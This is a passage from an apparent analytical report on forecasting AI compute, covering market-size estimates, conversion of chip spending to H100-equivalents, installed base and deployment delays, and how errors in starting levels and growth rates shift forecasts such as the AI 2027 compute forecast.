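Global Market Insights published its forecast in October 2026, so it had much more information, but it still put the 2026 market at only $193.3 billion. If Nvidia kept its 83% share, its part would be about $160 billion, which is roughly the company's revenue from computing products in just the six months to late October.

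Some of these forecasts failed because they started from the wrong total. Grand View Research expected data-centre GPU sales to grow 13-fold between 2024 and 2033, but from a base of $14.5 billion that reaches only $190 billion. The same growth from Nvidia's $102.3 billion would give $1.3 trillion. Correcting the starting point would fix most of the error in Grand View's forecast for the next few years. Versha V. had a reasonable total for 2024 but expected growth of only about 13% a year, so the same correction would fix almost none of the error in that forecast.

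### Do the errors lean one way?

All of these forecasts were too low or look likely to be. This is only weak evidence of a general rule, because the forecasts all cover the same boom. An analyst who underestimated demand for AI in 2024 would have underestimated sales of both chips and servers, so ten low forecasts may mostly reflect the same mistake.

Because of a selection effect, a list of forecasts that have already failed will also contain too many low ones. If sales in 2026 already exceed a forecast for 2030, that forecast looks too low today, but a forecast that is too high can't fail in the same way until 2030. Grand View's projection of $1.5 trillion for GPU servers in 2033 may turn out to be far too high, but nobody can check it yet.

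Firms' growth assumptions also vary too much for a forecaster to correct every new forecast by adding a fixed percentage. MarketsandMarkets' *GPU Server Market* forecasts that spending on GPU servers will rise from $171 billion in 2025 to $731 billion in 2030, or 34% a year. The same firm's GPU report forecasts that spending on the GPUs themselves will grow 14% a year, from $120 billion to $228 billion. If both forecasts were right, GPUs would fall from 70% of the value of GPU servers to 31%. Nothing in recent server prices suggests such a change, so at least one of the forecasts is probably wrong. A percentage large enough to correct the GPU forecast could make the server forecast far too high.

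Forecasts made between 2023 and 2025 that predicted growth below 20% a year were a poor basis for estimating compute even one or two years ahead. Nvidia's most recent reported revenue was a better minimum for the next year's market than most of the sellers' forecasts.

### What does a billion dollars buy?

Even a correct dollar figure doesn't determine the amount of computing power. The conversion is:

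C = S × c × p / P

where C is computing power in H100e, S is spending, c is the fraction of it that goes to AI chips, p is the performance of each chip in H100e, and P is its price. The table shows what $1 billion would buy if all of it went to one kind of chip. It uses Epoch's central price estimates and the performance ratings from earlier sections.

| Chip | Price | Chips | H100e per chip | Computing power (H100e) |
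|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H20, 2024 | $12,200 | 82,000 | 0.15 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 2023 | $30,700 | 33,000 | 1.0 | 33,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 2025 | $25,600 | 39,000 | 1.0 | 39,000 |
| Nvidia B200, 2025 | $37,200 | 27,000 | 2.5 | 67,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 2.3 | 192,000 |

A billion dollars spent on H100s bought 20% more computing power in 2025 than in 2023 because the price fell. The same amount spent on B200s in 2025 would have bought about twice as much computing power as the 2023 H100s provided.

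The difference between Nvidia's chips and Google's is larger still, partly because the prices include different profits. Google pays Broadcom for TPUs it helped design, while Nvidia's customers pay for Nvidia's profit too. A forecaster who used dollars to compare companies' computing power would therefore underestimate Google's. Profit margins can also change. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If competition reduced it to 60% and costs stayed the same, prices would fall by 37% and the same spending would buy 59% more chips.

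The fraction spent on chips depends on what the dollar figure covers. At the 2025 H100 price, $1 billion spent only on GPUs buys about 39,000 chips. If the $1 billion is for complete servers that cost 38% more than their GPUs, it buys about 28,000. If it covers servers of every kind and 43% goes to Nvidia, it buys about 17,000. Mistaking a total for all servers for a GPU total could more than double the estimated computing power.

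This fraction also changes over time. Computing products accounted for 75% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2023, 82% in fiscal 2024 and 89% in fiscal 2025, with networking making up the rest. Data-centre revenue grew 7.7-fold over those two years, while computing revenue grew ninefold. The share then fell to 84% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, as sales of networking equipment for 72-chip racks increased. Total data-centre revenue therefore understates growth in chip spending from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025 and overstates it in the following three quarters.

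More memory can raise a chip's price without raising its rated speed. The H200 has 61 GB more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. Epoch estimates that the extra memory costs about $1,000 to produce and could add $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual margin. If an H100 cost $25,000 and an H200 $29,000, the same budget would buy 14% less computing power in H200s. The H200 could still be the better purchase for running large models, but a forecast in H100e wouldn't reflect that benefit.

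Memory prices have also affected server spending. IDC's figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply that the average GPU server cost 44% more than a year earlier, and the dollar total doesn't show how much of the increase paid for extra computing power.

A forecaster can estimate growth in computing power by multiplying the growth in chip spending by the growth in computing power per dollar. Going from an H100 in 2023 to a B200 in 2025 roughly doubled computing power per dollar, an improvement of about 44% a year. Nvidia's computing revenue grew about 1.57-fold in fiscal 2026. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 2.3-fold a year, not far below the 2.5-fold that Juniewicz and You found for all AI chips. A forecaster who looked only at spending would have predicted 1.57-fold growth, a difference that compounds to more than a factor of two over two years.

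## How does a count of shipments become an installed base?

Chip databases mostly record sales, while a compute forecast usually needs the computing power in service. Getting from one to the other takes four steps: add up past sales, remove retired and failed chips, leave out chips that aren't running yet, and convert the rest to a common unit. As a formula:

C = Σ Nᵢₐ × uₐ × vₐ × pᵢ

where Nᵢₐ is the number of chips of type i sold a years ago, uₐ is the fraction of chips of that age that owners have switched on, vₐ is the fraction of those still in service, and pᵢ is the performance of one chip in H100e.

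Companies rarely publish uₐ or vₐ, so forecasters tend to assume that every chip starts running d years after sale and retires L years after sale. If sales have long grown g-fold a year, the total ever sold has grown at the same rate, so the total L years ago was g^(−L) of today's. Those chips have now retired. Similarly, g^(−d) of today's total was sold at least d years ago and has started running. The share of all chips ever sold that is still in service is therefore g^(−d) − g^(−L).

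The table uses a delay of six months and a life of four years.

| Yearly growth in sales | Not yet running | In service | Retired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5-fold | 37% | 61% | 2.6% |
| 2-fold | 29% | 64% | 6.3% |
| 1.5-fold | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| 1.3-fold | 12% | 53% | 35% |

The share of shipped chips in service is almost the same whether sales grow 2.5-fold or 1.5-fold. At the faster rate, most of the chips not in service are new ones that have not started running yet, while at the slower rate many are old ones that have left service.

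### Retirement and failure

At roughly the present growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the assumed lifetime of a chip hardly affects the estimate of the installed base. Epoch AI considers a life of three to six years likely. With a three-year life, 6.4% of the computing power ever sold would have been retired, and with a six-year life, 0.4%.

The actual share of old chips is even smaller, because sales grew even faster in the past. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the growth in new capacity at about sixfold in 2023. Nvidia's computing revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 was about $11.3 billion, enough to buy 750,000 to 1.1 million A100s at Epoch's prices. Those chips equal 240,000 to 360,000 H100e, or 2–3% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. They make up about a tenth of the number of chips it had sold, so chip lifetimes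 matter more to a forecaster who counts units than to one who counts H100e.

Epoch's Nvidia data start in 2022, so the total for the end of 2025 contains no chips more than four years old. Subtracting another 2.6% for a four-year life would remove the oldest chips twice. From 2026 onwards, forecasters do need to subtract chips that pass that age, because Epoch doesn't model retirements or failures.

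If sales growth slowed, retirements would rise only after some years. If growth dropped from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, 3.6% of the computing power ever sold would be more than four years old after one year, and 17% after four years. In that fourth year, chips reaching retirement would equal 35% of new sales. A forecaster who still ignored retirement would by then overestimate the installed base's growth.

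Fast growth limits losses from failure less than losses from retirement, because new chips can fail too. Meta reported in 2024 that, over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faulty GPU memory 72 times. If each of these interruptions had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed per year. When shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, the average chip ever sold is 13 months old, but a 9% annual failure rate would still have removed about 9% of all chips sold, more than three times as many as retirement after four years.

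That is better read as an upper limit for Meta's cluster than as an estimate for the industry. A restart or repair can fix many faults, and suppliers replace some broken chips under warranty. Permanent failures of 1% a year would have removed only about 1% of the chips. Operators rarely publish how many chips they scrap, which would settle the question.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies' accounts spread the cost of servers over an expected useful life, and the length of that life has become controversial. In early 2025 Amazon shortened it from six years to five for some servers, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years. That November the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by depreciating equipment over long periods when Nvidia releases a new generation every two to three years.

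The assumed service life has a large effect on profits but, at present growth, a much smaller effect on the installed base. Epoch AI puts capital spending on xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at $6 billion in 2024. Spreading that over three years instead of six raises the annual cost from $1 billion to $2 billion. With a six-month delay before chips start work, retiring them after three years instead of six would leave about 10% less computing power in service. Even a two-year life would reduce it by only about 25%.

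A chip can also lose much of its value long before its owner has a reason to switch it off. In August 2025, according to SemiAnalysis surveys cited by Epoch, an H100 rented for about $1.30 an hour and a GB200 for $3.30. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so customers paid about the same per unit of computing power on either chip. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about 15 cents an hour. Cooling and maintenance add to that, but the rent was still well above the cost of running the chip.

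In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, most of them older Hoppers. The first 100,000 had been running since September 2024, so the deal is good evidence that demand for Hoppers lasts beyond 20 months. We can't infer much from it about demand in years five and six.

A shortage of electricity could lead operators to retire old chips that are still profitable. Per kilowatt of server power, an A100 provides about 0.39 H100e, an H100 0.78 and a GB200 1.38. An operator that can't get more power could replace its A100s with GB200s and get about 3.5 times as much compute from the same amount of electricity. GB200 racks need different cooling and much more power per rack, so the swap may require rebuilding the data hall.

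### Chips sold but not running

Delays currently matter far more than retirements. At 2.5-fold annual growth, about 63% of the computing power sold is running if the delay is six months, 80% if it is three months, and 90% if it is six weeks.

Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a central value of one. The delay covers server assembly as well as installation in the data centre. Applying the delay to each company's purchases gives these central estimates for the end of 2025:

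| Company | Owned (H100e) | Running (H100e) | Share running | 90% range for the share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 4.98 million | 3.42 million | 69% | 55–88% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.72 million | 74% | 62–91% |

Both shares are below 80% mainly because the two companies' holdings grew faster than the world's. Google's grew 3.7-fold in 2025 and Meta's 2.8-fold. Together they would have had about 2.1 million H100e waiting to start, more than the 1.74 million that Epoch estimates OpenAI was using. Nobody has counted the waiting chips, so the 2.1 million figure depends on the assumed delay.

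Epoch acknowledges that detailed evidence on delays is lacking. CoreWeave provides one of the few direct figures. It disclosed an installation time of about three months, which it had reduced to "within weeks" by late 2025. CoreWeave's business depends on renting out chips quickly, so it may install them faster than the average buyer. Its figure also excludes the time chips spend with server makers.

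Technical faults can delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. A forecaster who assumed the normal delay between delivery and use would have overestimated the computing power in service that spring. As of September 2026, Epoch knew of no comparable problem with the GB300 or other current chips.

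Shortages of finished buildings and power have also caused delays. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. He didn't say how many. In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year by about 3% because a developer was late in finishing a data centre. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) forecasts how many AI agents the chips produced through 2027 could run, and warns that data-centre construction could delay the hardware's start.

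Epoch gives a reason to doubt that huge numbers of chips are idle. Customers who can't install chips should eventually stop buying them, so continued sales growth suggests there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past. This argument is reasonable over several years but weak over a few quarters, since a company may buy chips early to secure its place in the queue. Sales could therefore remain strong for some time during a shortage of buildings, while the installed base fell behind.

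Using one typical delay for every chip introduces another error. In an extreme example from Epoch, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. The typical delay is one year, which at 2.5-fold growth implies that 40% of the computing power is running. The true share is 60%, because a third of the newest and largest batch is already in use.

For a single company, one site's opening date can matter more than the average delay. Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 GB200s running by October 2025 and another 110,000 Blackwells by April 2026. Epoch estimated a one-in-three chance that part of the second group was running on 31 December 2025. Counting the whole second group would have raised the capacity of the two Colossus sites by half, from 554,000 to 832,000 H100e.

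Electricity use can be used to estimate how many chips are running without sales figures. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch divided this among Nvidia's chips according to the power each needs and got 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

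The power method mostly avoids the problem of delays, though Epoch still needs the delay to work out how many of OpenAI's chips were Blackwells. Its accuracy also depends on who supplied the power figure. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, which comes from an investor memo by OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Even an exact list of running chips has no single total in H100e, because the relative speed of two chips depends on the task. Epoch AI's older estimate of computing power, with data up to mid-2024, compared chips by their speed in a 16-bit number format. Its newer data use 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The change only affects chips that don't also double their speed. Based on reported speeds, Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 of an H100 in 8-bit operations and 0.35 in 16-bit, about a third more.

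The older estimate also treated every Nvidia chip sold from 2023 onwards as an H100, so comparing it with newer figures to measure growth would capture the change in method as well as any change in the number of chips.

Smaller number formats widen the gap between old and new hardware. The comparison below uses specifications from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and sets the H100 to 1. The H100 has no special hardware for 4-bit numbers, so the 4-bit row uses its 8-bit speed.

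| What is compared | H200 | B200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8-bit speed | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit speed | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Memory capacity | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (reading speed) | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Totals in H100e, the usual unit, can leave out real performance gains. The GB200 and GB300 both count as about 2.5 H100e per chip, so replacing a GB200 with a GB300 doesn't change the total. But according to Epoch AI, a 72-chip GB300 rack has 50% more 4-bit speed and 54% more memory than a GB200 rack, with the same memory bandwidth. The real gain could be anywhere from zero to about 50%, depending on whether bandwidth, 4-bit arithmetic or memory capacity limits the work.

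Memory matters especially for agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks in many steps. To produce each new token, a chip must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill the HBM, so operators have to move parts of the record to slower memory. Large models also run across many chips, and slow links between them can leave the processors idle.

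*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and these links. By that index, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The average H100e sold therefore came with about 77% more capacity for running agents than a year earlier.

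The index uses the same sales data, so it doesn't make the chip counts more accurate. It also suits only some forecasts, because someone estimating the arithmetic available for training has less reason to prefer it to 8-bit speed.

The effect of a delay between a chip's sale and its use depends on the unit used to measure capacity. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, a six-month delay means that 62% of the computing power sold is running. If agentic capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, the same delay means that only 47% of the agentic capacity sold is running, because the newest chips account for more of the total.

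## How much does an error in the estimates change a compute forecast?

Most compute forecasts have two main inputs, the starting level of computing power and its growth rate. An error in the starting level moves every forecast date by the same amount, while an error in the growth rate compounds each year.

### Errors in the starting level

If computing power starts at C₀ and grows g-fold a year, it reaches C₀ × gᵗ after t years. If the estimate of C₀ is wrong by a factor k, the forecast date of any milestone is wrong by

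Δt = ln k / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The size of the milestone doesn't appear in the formula, so the dates for 50 million and 500 million H100e move equally. The table gives the error in months.

| Error in the starting level | 1.5-fold yearly growth | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 12 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Twofold | 21 | 9.1 | 6.0 |

At the current growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, an error the size of Epoch AI's 15% Blackwell shortfall shifts the dates in a forecast by about eight weeks. The two ends of a typical Epoch 90% interval differ by a factor of two, which would shift the dates by nine months.

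The same counting error will shift a forecast more if compute growth slows. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that growth will fall from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031. At 1.25-fold growth, a twofold error would move the forecast date of a compute milestone by about three years.

### Errors in the growth rate

If a forecaster assumes that compute grows by a factor of ĝ each year when the true factor is g, the forecast is wrong by a factor of (ĝ / g)ᵗ after t years. Using 3.3 instead of 2.5 makes the forecast 32% too high after one year, 74% too high after two, and 2.3 times too high after three. The growth error becomes larger than a 15% error in the starting level after six months, and larger than a twofold error in the starting level after two and a half years.

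Over longer periods, the assumption about when growth will slow can matter more than any plausible counting error. Europe 2031 projects that world capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. If capacity instead grew 2.2-fold every year for those five years, it would reach about 1,550 gigawatts, about four times as much.

### When a biased source still gives the right growth rate

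Suppose a source's estimate is b₁ times the true figure in one year and b₂ times the true figure in the next. The growth it shows is

measured growth = g × b₂ / b₁

If the bias is constant, b₁ and b₂ cancel, so an analyst whose assumed chip prices are always 10% too high will still get the growth rate exactly right.

This rule does not hold when the data's coverage changes. In a January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales data, the computing power sold rose by 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, from 534,000 to 925,000 H100e. But the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. For Nvidia and Google alone, the increase was 30%. Epoch AI says that the effect on its growth rate is probably minimal because the other companies made up less than 10% of production at that point, but in its own table they account for 25% of that quarter's computing power.

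The bias can also change while coverage stays the same. Epoch's model counted 7.5% more Hoppers than Nvidia disclosed and 15% fewer Blackwells, so its overcount became an undercount as Nvidia's sales moved from Hopper to Blackwell. If this change took two years and true growth was 2.5-fold a year, the model would show growth of only about 2.2-fold a year.

### Doubling every seven months or every nine?

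Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the computing power sold each quarter. The earlier one, fitted to data from 2022 onwards, is 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. The newer one, in *Trends in AI* (2026), is 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

The earlier period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold as Nvidia began selling the H100 in volume. We can measure the effect of including 2023 by fitting a trend to the logarithms of quarterly sales, as Epoch did, and changing only the starting date. These results use the January 2026 table through the third quarter of 2025 and leave out the incomplete quarters at either end.

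| Companies included | Yearly growth, fitted from Q2 2022 | Yearly growth, fitted from Q1 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All in the table | 3.9-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Nvidia and Google | 3.6-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Nvidia only | 3.3-fold | 2.7-fold |

For Nvidia alone, where coverage doesn't change, starting the fit later lowers the growth rate by 18%. Epoch's two published rates differ by 24%, so the fitting window explains about 70% of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Newer quarters, revised estimates and the change in coverage can explain the rest.

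Including the incomplete quarters at both ends of the table also lowers the rate for all companies from 3.9 to 3.4, so Epoch may have included them when it calculated 3.3. The last quarter contains only about a month of Nvidia's and Google's sales.

The 2.5-fold rate is the better starting point for a forecast made now, because a surge like the one in 2023 would be hard to repeat from a much larger base. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

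Spending data give a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending at about 70% a year. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2023, computing power would grow 2.5-fold a year. This is only a partial check, since the 49% comes from the same kind of sales and price estimates. With the older estimate that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, growth would be 2.2-fold, and the forecast after three years would be about a third lower.

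Both published rates are for new sales, and the total computing power ever sold can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that this total tripled in 2025, while new computing power grew 2.7-fold.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. It is a supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

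Dean divided this growth into two parts. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as fast per unit of area, in line with a historical trend from Epoch, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean based the second figure on advanced packaging and HBM, which were expected to limit production. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix projected that demand for HBM would grow at the same rate. Dean expected the output of both to double each year, but divided that rate by 1.2 because newer chips and memory are harder to make.

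The table compares the forecast with Epoch's later estimates, in millions of H100e.

| | Dean | Epoch | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Produced in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | −6% |
| Produced in 2025 | 11 | 13–14 | −15% to −21% |
| Total at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | +23% |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 | −10% |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only about six weeks behind Epoch's estimate, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean's starting total was higher than Epoch's, but the assumed growth was too slow. If Dean had started from 6.9 million and kept the same growth for 2025, the forecast would have been 14.6 million, or 27% too low.

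Some of the difference in the starting totals comes from definitions. Dean assumed 2 million H100e existed before 2023, while Epoch's data begin in 2022 and show fewer than 300,000 sold that year. Dean also removed chips from the total after about four years, which Epoch doesn't do.

Dean correctly predicted what would limit production. Packaging constrained output in late 2024 and HBM did so through 2025, according to *Venkat Somala*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's work. Packaging also grew about as fast as Dean expected before the deduction for difficulty. Nvidia's allocation of CoWoS wafers rose from 200,000 in 2024 to 425,000 in 2025, or 2.1-fold, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Alderson quotes in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* Without the deduction, Dean's method gives growth of 2 × 1.35, or 2.7-fold, which matches Epoch's later estimate for 2025. The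 forecast with the deduction may prove more accurate for 2026, when Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia's allocation to grow only 1.4-fold.

### The forecast for 2026

Dean expected 25 million H100e of production in 2026 and a total of 40 million at the end of the year. Complete figures aren't available yet, but an extrapolation suggests that both forecasts are somewhat low. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, they would add up to about 29 million in 2026 and bring the total to 49 million. The total would reach 40 million around the end of September, three months earlier than Dean expected.

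Recent sales are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If Nvidia's chips sold for $40,000 to $50,000 each and were about as fast as a Blackwell, its revenue for the quarter ending in October would represent 4.3 million to 5.4 million H100e. If the other companies sold only as much as a year earlier, about 0.7 million, the total was 7 million to 8.1 million. The extrapolation gives 8 million for the quarter, while Dean's annual figure implies about 6.7 million.

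*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), a DIGITIMES article about Epoch's data-centre research, reports that more than 60 large sites represent 12 million H100e, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That seems to imply a world total of about 44 million H100e in July 2026, but the extrapolation above gives only about 31 million sold by the end of June. Some of the sites are still under construction, so the 12 million probably includes capacity that wasn't running yet.

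Dean's electricity forecast was much less accurate than the chip forecast. It put AI data centres at 15 gigawatts in 2025, half the figure Europe 2031 gives for the start of 2026. Dean had assumed that each H100e would need only 750 watts. Definitions of capacity may account for some of the gap, but a forecaster could have had nearly the right number of chips and still been wrong about electricity demand by a factor of two.

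### Does the match test the research firms?

We can infer very little about research firms' accuracy from the forecast's success, because the growth rate mattered most, and it came from suppliers' plans, Epoch's hardware trend and Dean's own judgement.

Outside estimates of purchases mainly affected the forecast's starting level. Dean worked from a report that the ten largest buyers took about 1.8 million Nvidia chips in 2024, or 60% of the total, which implied 3 million H100e from Nvidia. If that report had missed a quarter of the chips, as Omdia's figures for the four largest cloud companies may have done, Nvidia's total would have been 4 million H100e and the world's 9.5 million instead of 8.5 million. Correcting the error would have brought every milestone forward by only seven weeks, so the global forecast would have looked reasonable either way.

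Both estimates in the comparison also rely on public information about Nvidia's sales, so they could share some mistakes.

### Why forecasts for one company or country are more exposed

Dean relied more on Omdia's data when dividing computing power among companies. According to Omdia, Microsoft spent $31 billion on servers in 2024, which was 55% of its capital spending. Dean treated all of this as spending on AI servers and assumed the share would rise to 70% in 2025. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending for that year, so $56 billion would go to AI servers. At $23,000 per H100e, that would buy 2.4 million H100e.

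Even in this case, the result was more sensitive to another input than to Omdia's figure. Keeping the share at 55% would have given 1.9 million H100e, while keeping the 2024 cost of $39,000 per H100e would have given 1.4 million.

The next table compares the results with Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100e. For Google, Meta and xAI, Dean's figure is the starting stock plus the predicted gain.

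| Company | Dean | Epoch | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 4.0 | 5.0 | −20% |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 | +17% |
| xAI | 1.5 | 0.6–0.7 | more than double |
| Leading AI developer (OpenAI) | 1.6 | 1.7 | −6% |

The xAI error came from Dean's use of the company's announced plan to spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. At Dean's cost per H100e, the growth Epoch estimates would have required only about $10 billion.

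For Google, Dean assumed that the cost per H100e would fall by 9%, from $22,000 to $20,000. But Google was replacing the TPU v5e with the v6e, which cut the chip price per H100e from about $13,600 to $4,400 in Epoch AI's data. Dean's forecast of how much compute Google would add in 2025 was about 40% below Epoch's estimate. Dean's starting figure for Google's compute was a third higher than Epoch's, which partly offset this error in the forecast total.

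In a world total, an overestimate for one company can offset an underestimate for another, and a mistake about a single product matters less. At 2.5-fold growth, Epoch's original overcount of Trainium2 would shift a forecast for that chip by about eight months but would shift a forecast of the world total by only two weeks.

Companies' growth rates also differ from the world's and from each other's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Applying one company's rate to the other would make a forecast wrong by a factor of 1.8 after two years.

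Forecasts for individual countries can also be wrong about where the chips are. An estimate might put 72% of the world's 20 million H100e in the United States and 10% in China. If 1 million of the H100e counted as American were actually in China, correcting the error would lower the American total by 7% and raise the Chinese total by 50%, without changing the world total.

The unit of measurement also affects estimates of a country's share of compute. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Applying the larger percentage to a total in H100e would overstate China's computing power by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about 11 months of growth.

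Forecasts of when a company will reach a given share of world compute are especially sensitive to the starting level, because shares change more slowly than totals. Epoch AI illustrates this with a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI together grow 33% faster than the world. The growth rate in the formula is then 1.33, and a 15% error in the world total moves the date by about six months instead of eight weeks. Epoch puts the two companies' combined share at 15–20% at the end of 2025, and the width of that range alone moves the date by a year.

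## How should a forecaster weight the estimates?

Averaging every published figure is a poor way to combine estimates of the AI chip market. The seven estimates of the 2024 data-centre GPU market average about $62 billion, with a median of $60 billion, but Nvidia alone sold at least $80 billion of these chips. Discarding the totals below that minimum leaves three estimates, which average $99 billion. Forecasters should therefore start with company figures and use outside estimates only for what those figures don't cover.

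### Start from what companies have reported

A forecaster can take a total from a disclosure or revenue figure and use estimates to divide it. Epoch AI did this when it adjusted the 2025 shares of Nvidia's largest customers to fit Nvidia's statements. It also kept the shares of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capital spending, with a little more for Oracle. These constraints rule out large errors in the group's combined share, but not in individual companies' shares.

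The total must cover the same chips as the estimates. Nvidia's revenue already includes the chips that smugglers later took to China, so adding Epoch's 663,000 smuggled H100e to a world total based on that revenue would count them twice. The smuggled chips matter only when a forecaster divides the total by country.

Reported revenue is also somewhat uncertain. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that Nvidia missed the deadline for its latest quarterly filing after finding "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, which it blamed on senior managers who hadn't reported their relationships or set the right tone. Such weaknesses don't by themselves mean the revenue is wrong. The board is also investigating possible export-control breaches, which would affect estimates of where the chips went more than estimates of how many Nvidia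 sold. A forecaster can keep using the reported revenue for now, but should check it again once Nvidia files.

### State errors as factors

Most chip counts come from multiplying and dividing uncertain inputs, so it makes sense to state their errors as factors. An estimate of 1 million with a factor of 2 has a range of 500,000 to 2 million. For a published range from L to H, the centre and the factor f are

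centre = √(L × H)

f = √(H / L)

Epoch's 90% range for smuggled chips is 294,000 to 1,593,000 H100 equivalents, so each end is a factor of 2.3 from the geometric midpoint. Its range for Nvidia's Hopper sales in the last quarter of 2024 is narrower, at 580,000 to 797,000, with each end a factor of 1.17 from the midpoint.

Two uncertainty factors are comparable only at the same confidence level. Epoch AI generally gives its data-centre estimates an 80% range of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 at 90%. For a factor f, the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln f divided by 1.645 for a 90% range or by 1.28 for an 80% range.

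If an estimate is the product of several inputs with independent errors, its factor follows from

ln f = √(Σ (ln fᵢ)²)

where fᵢ is the factor for input i. For example, an analyst might know the price of a chip to within a factor of 1.15 and its share of revenue to within 1.1. The resulting chip count has a factor of 1.18. Multiplying the two factors would give 1.27, which is too wide because both inputs are unlikely to be far off in the same direction.

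### Dividing a known total

Estimates for individual buyers often don't add up to the disclosed total. The simplest correction multiplies all of them by the same number, but a shaky estimate should usually move further than a solid one. A forecaster can instead divide the gap in proportion to each estimate's variance:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + (T − Σx) × vᵢ / Σv

where xᵢ is the original estimate, xᵢ′ is the corrected one, T is the disclosed total and vᵢ = (xᵢ × ln fᵢ)².

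Nvidia counted 1.3 million Hopper GPUs for four cloud companies in 2024, while Omdia's estimates for the same companies total 975,000. The last column below assumes a factor of 1.25 for Microsoft, 1.5 for Amazon and Google, and 2 for Oracle, which few analysts cover.

| Buyer | Omdia's estimate | Scaled equally | Scaled by uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 647,000 | 611,000 |
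| Amazon | 196,000 | 261,000 | 264,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 225,000 | 219,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 167,000 | 206,000 |
| Total | 975,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 |

The estimate for Oracle rises by 65% and the one for Microsoft by 26%. The result for Oracle depends heavily on the assumed factor. A factor of 2 may be too generous, because 206,000 chips would be 7.6% of the Hoppers sold that year, compared with the roughly 5% that Epoch attributes to Oracle. Nvidia's total may also include some undelivered orders, in which case the gap is smaller.

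### Combining estimates of the same quantity

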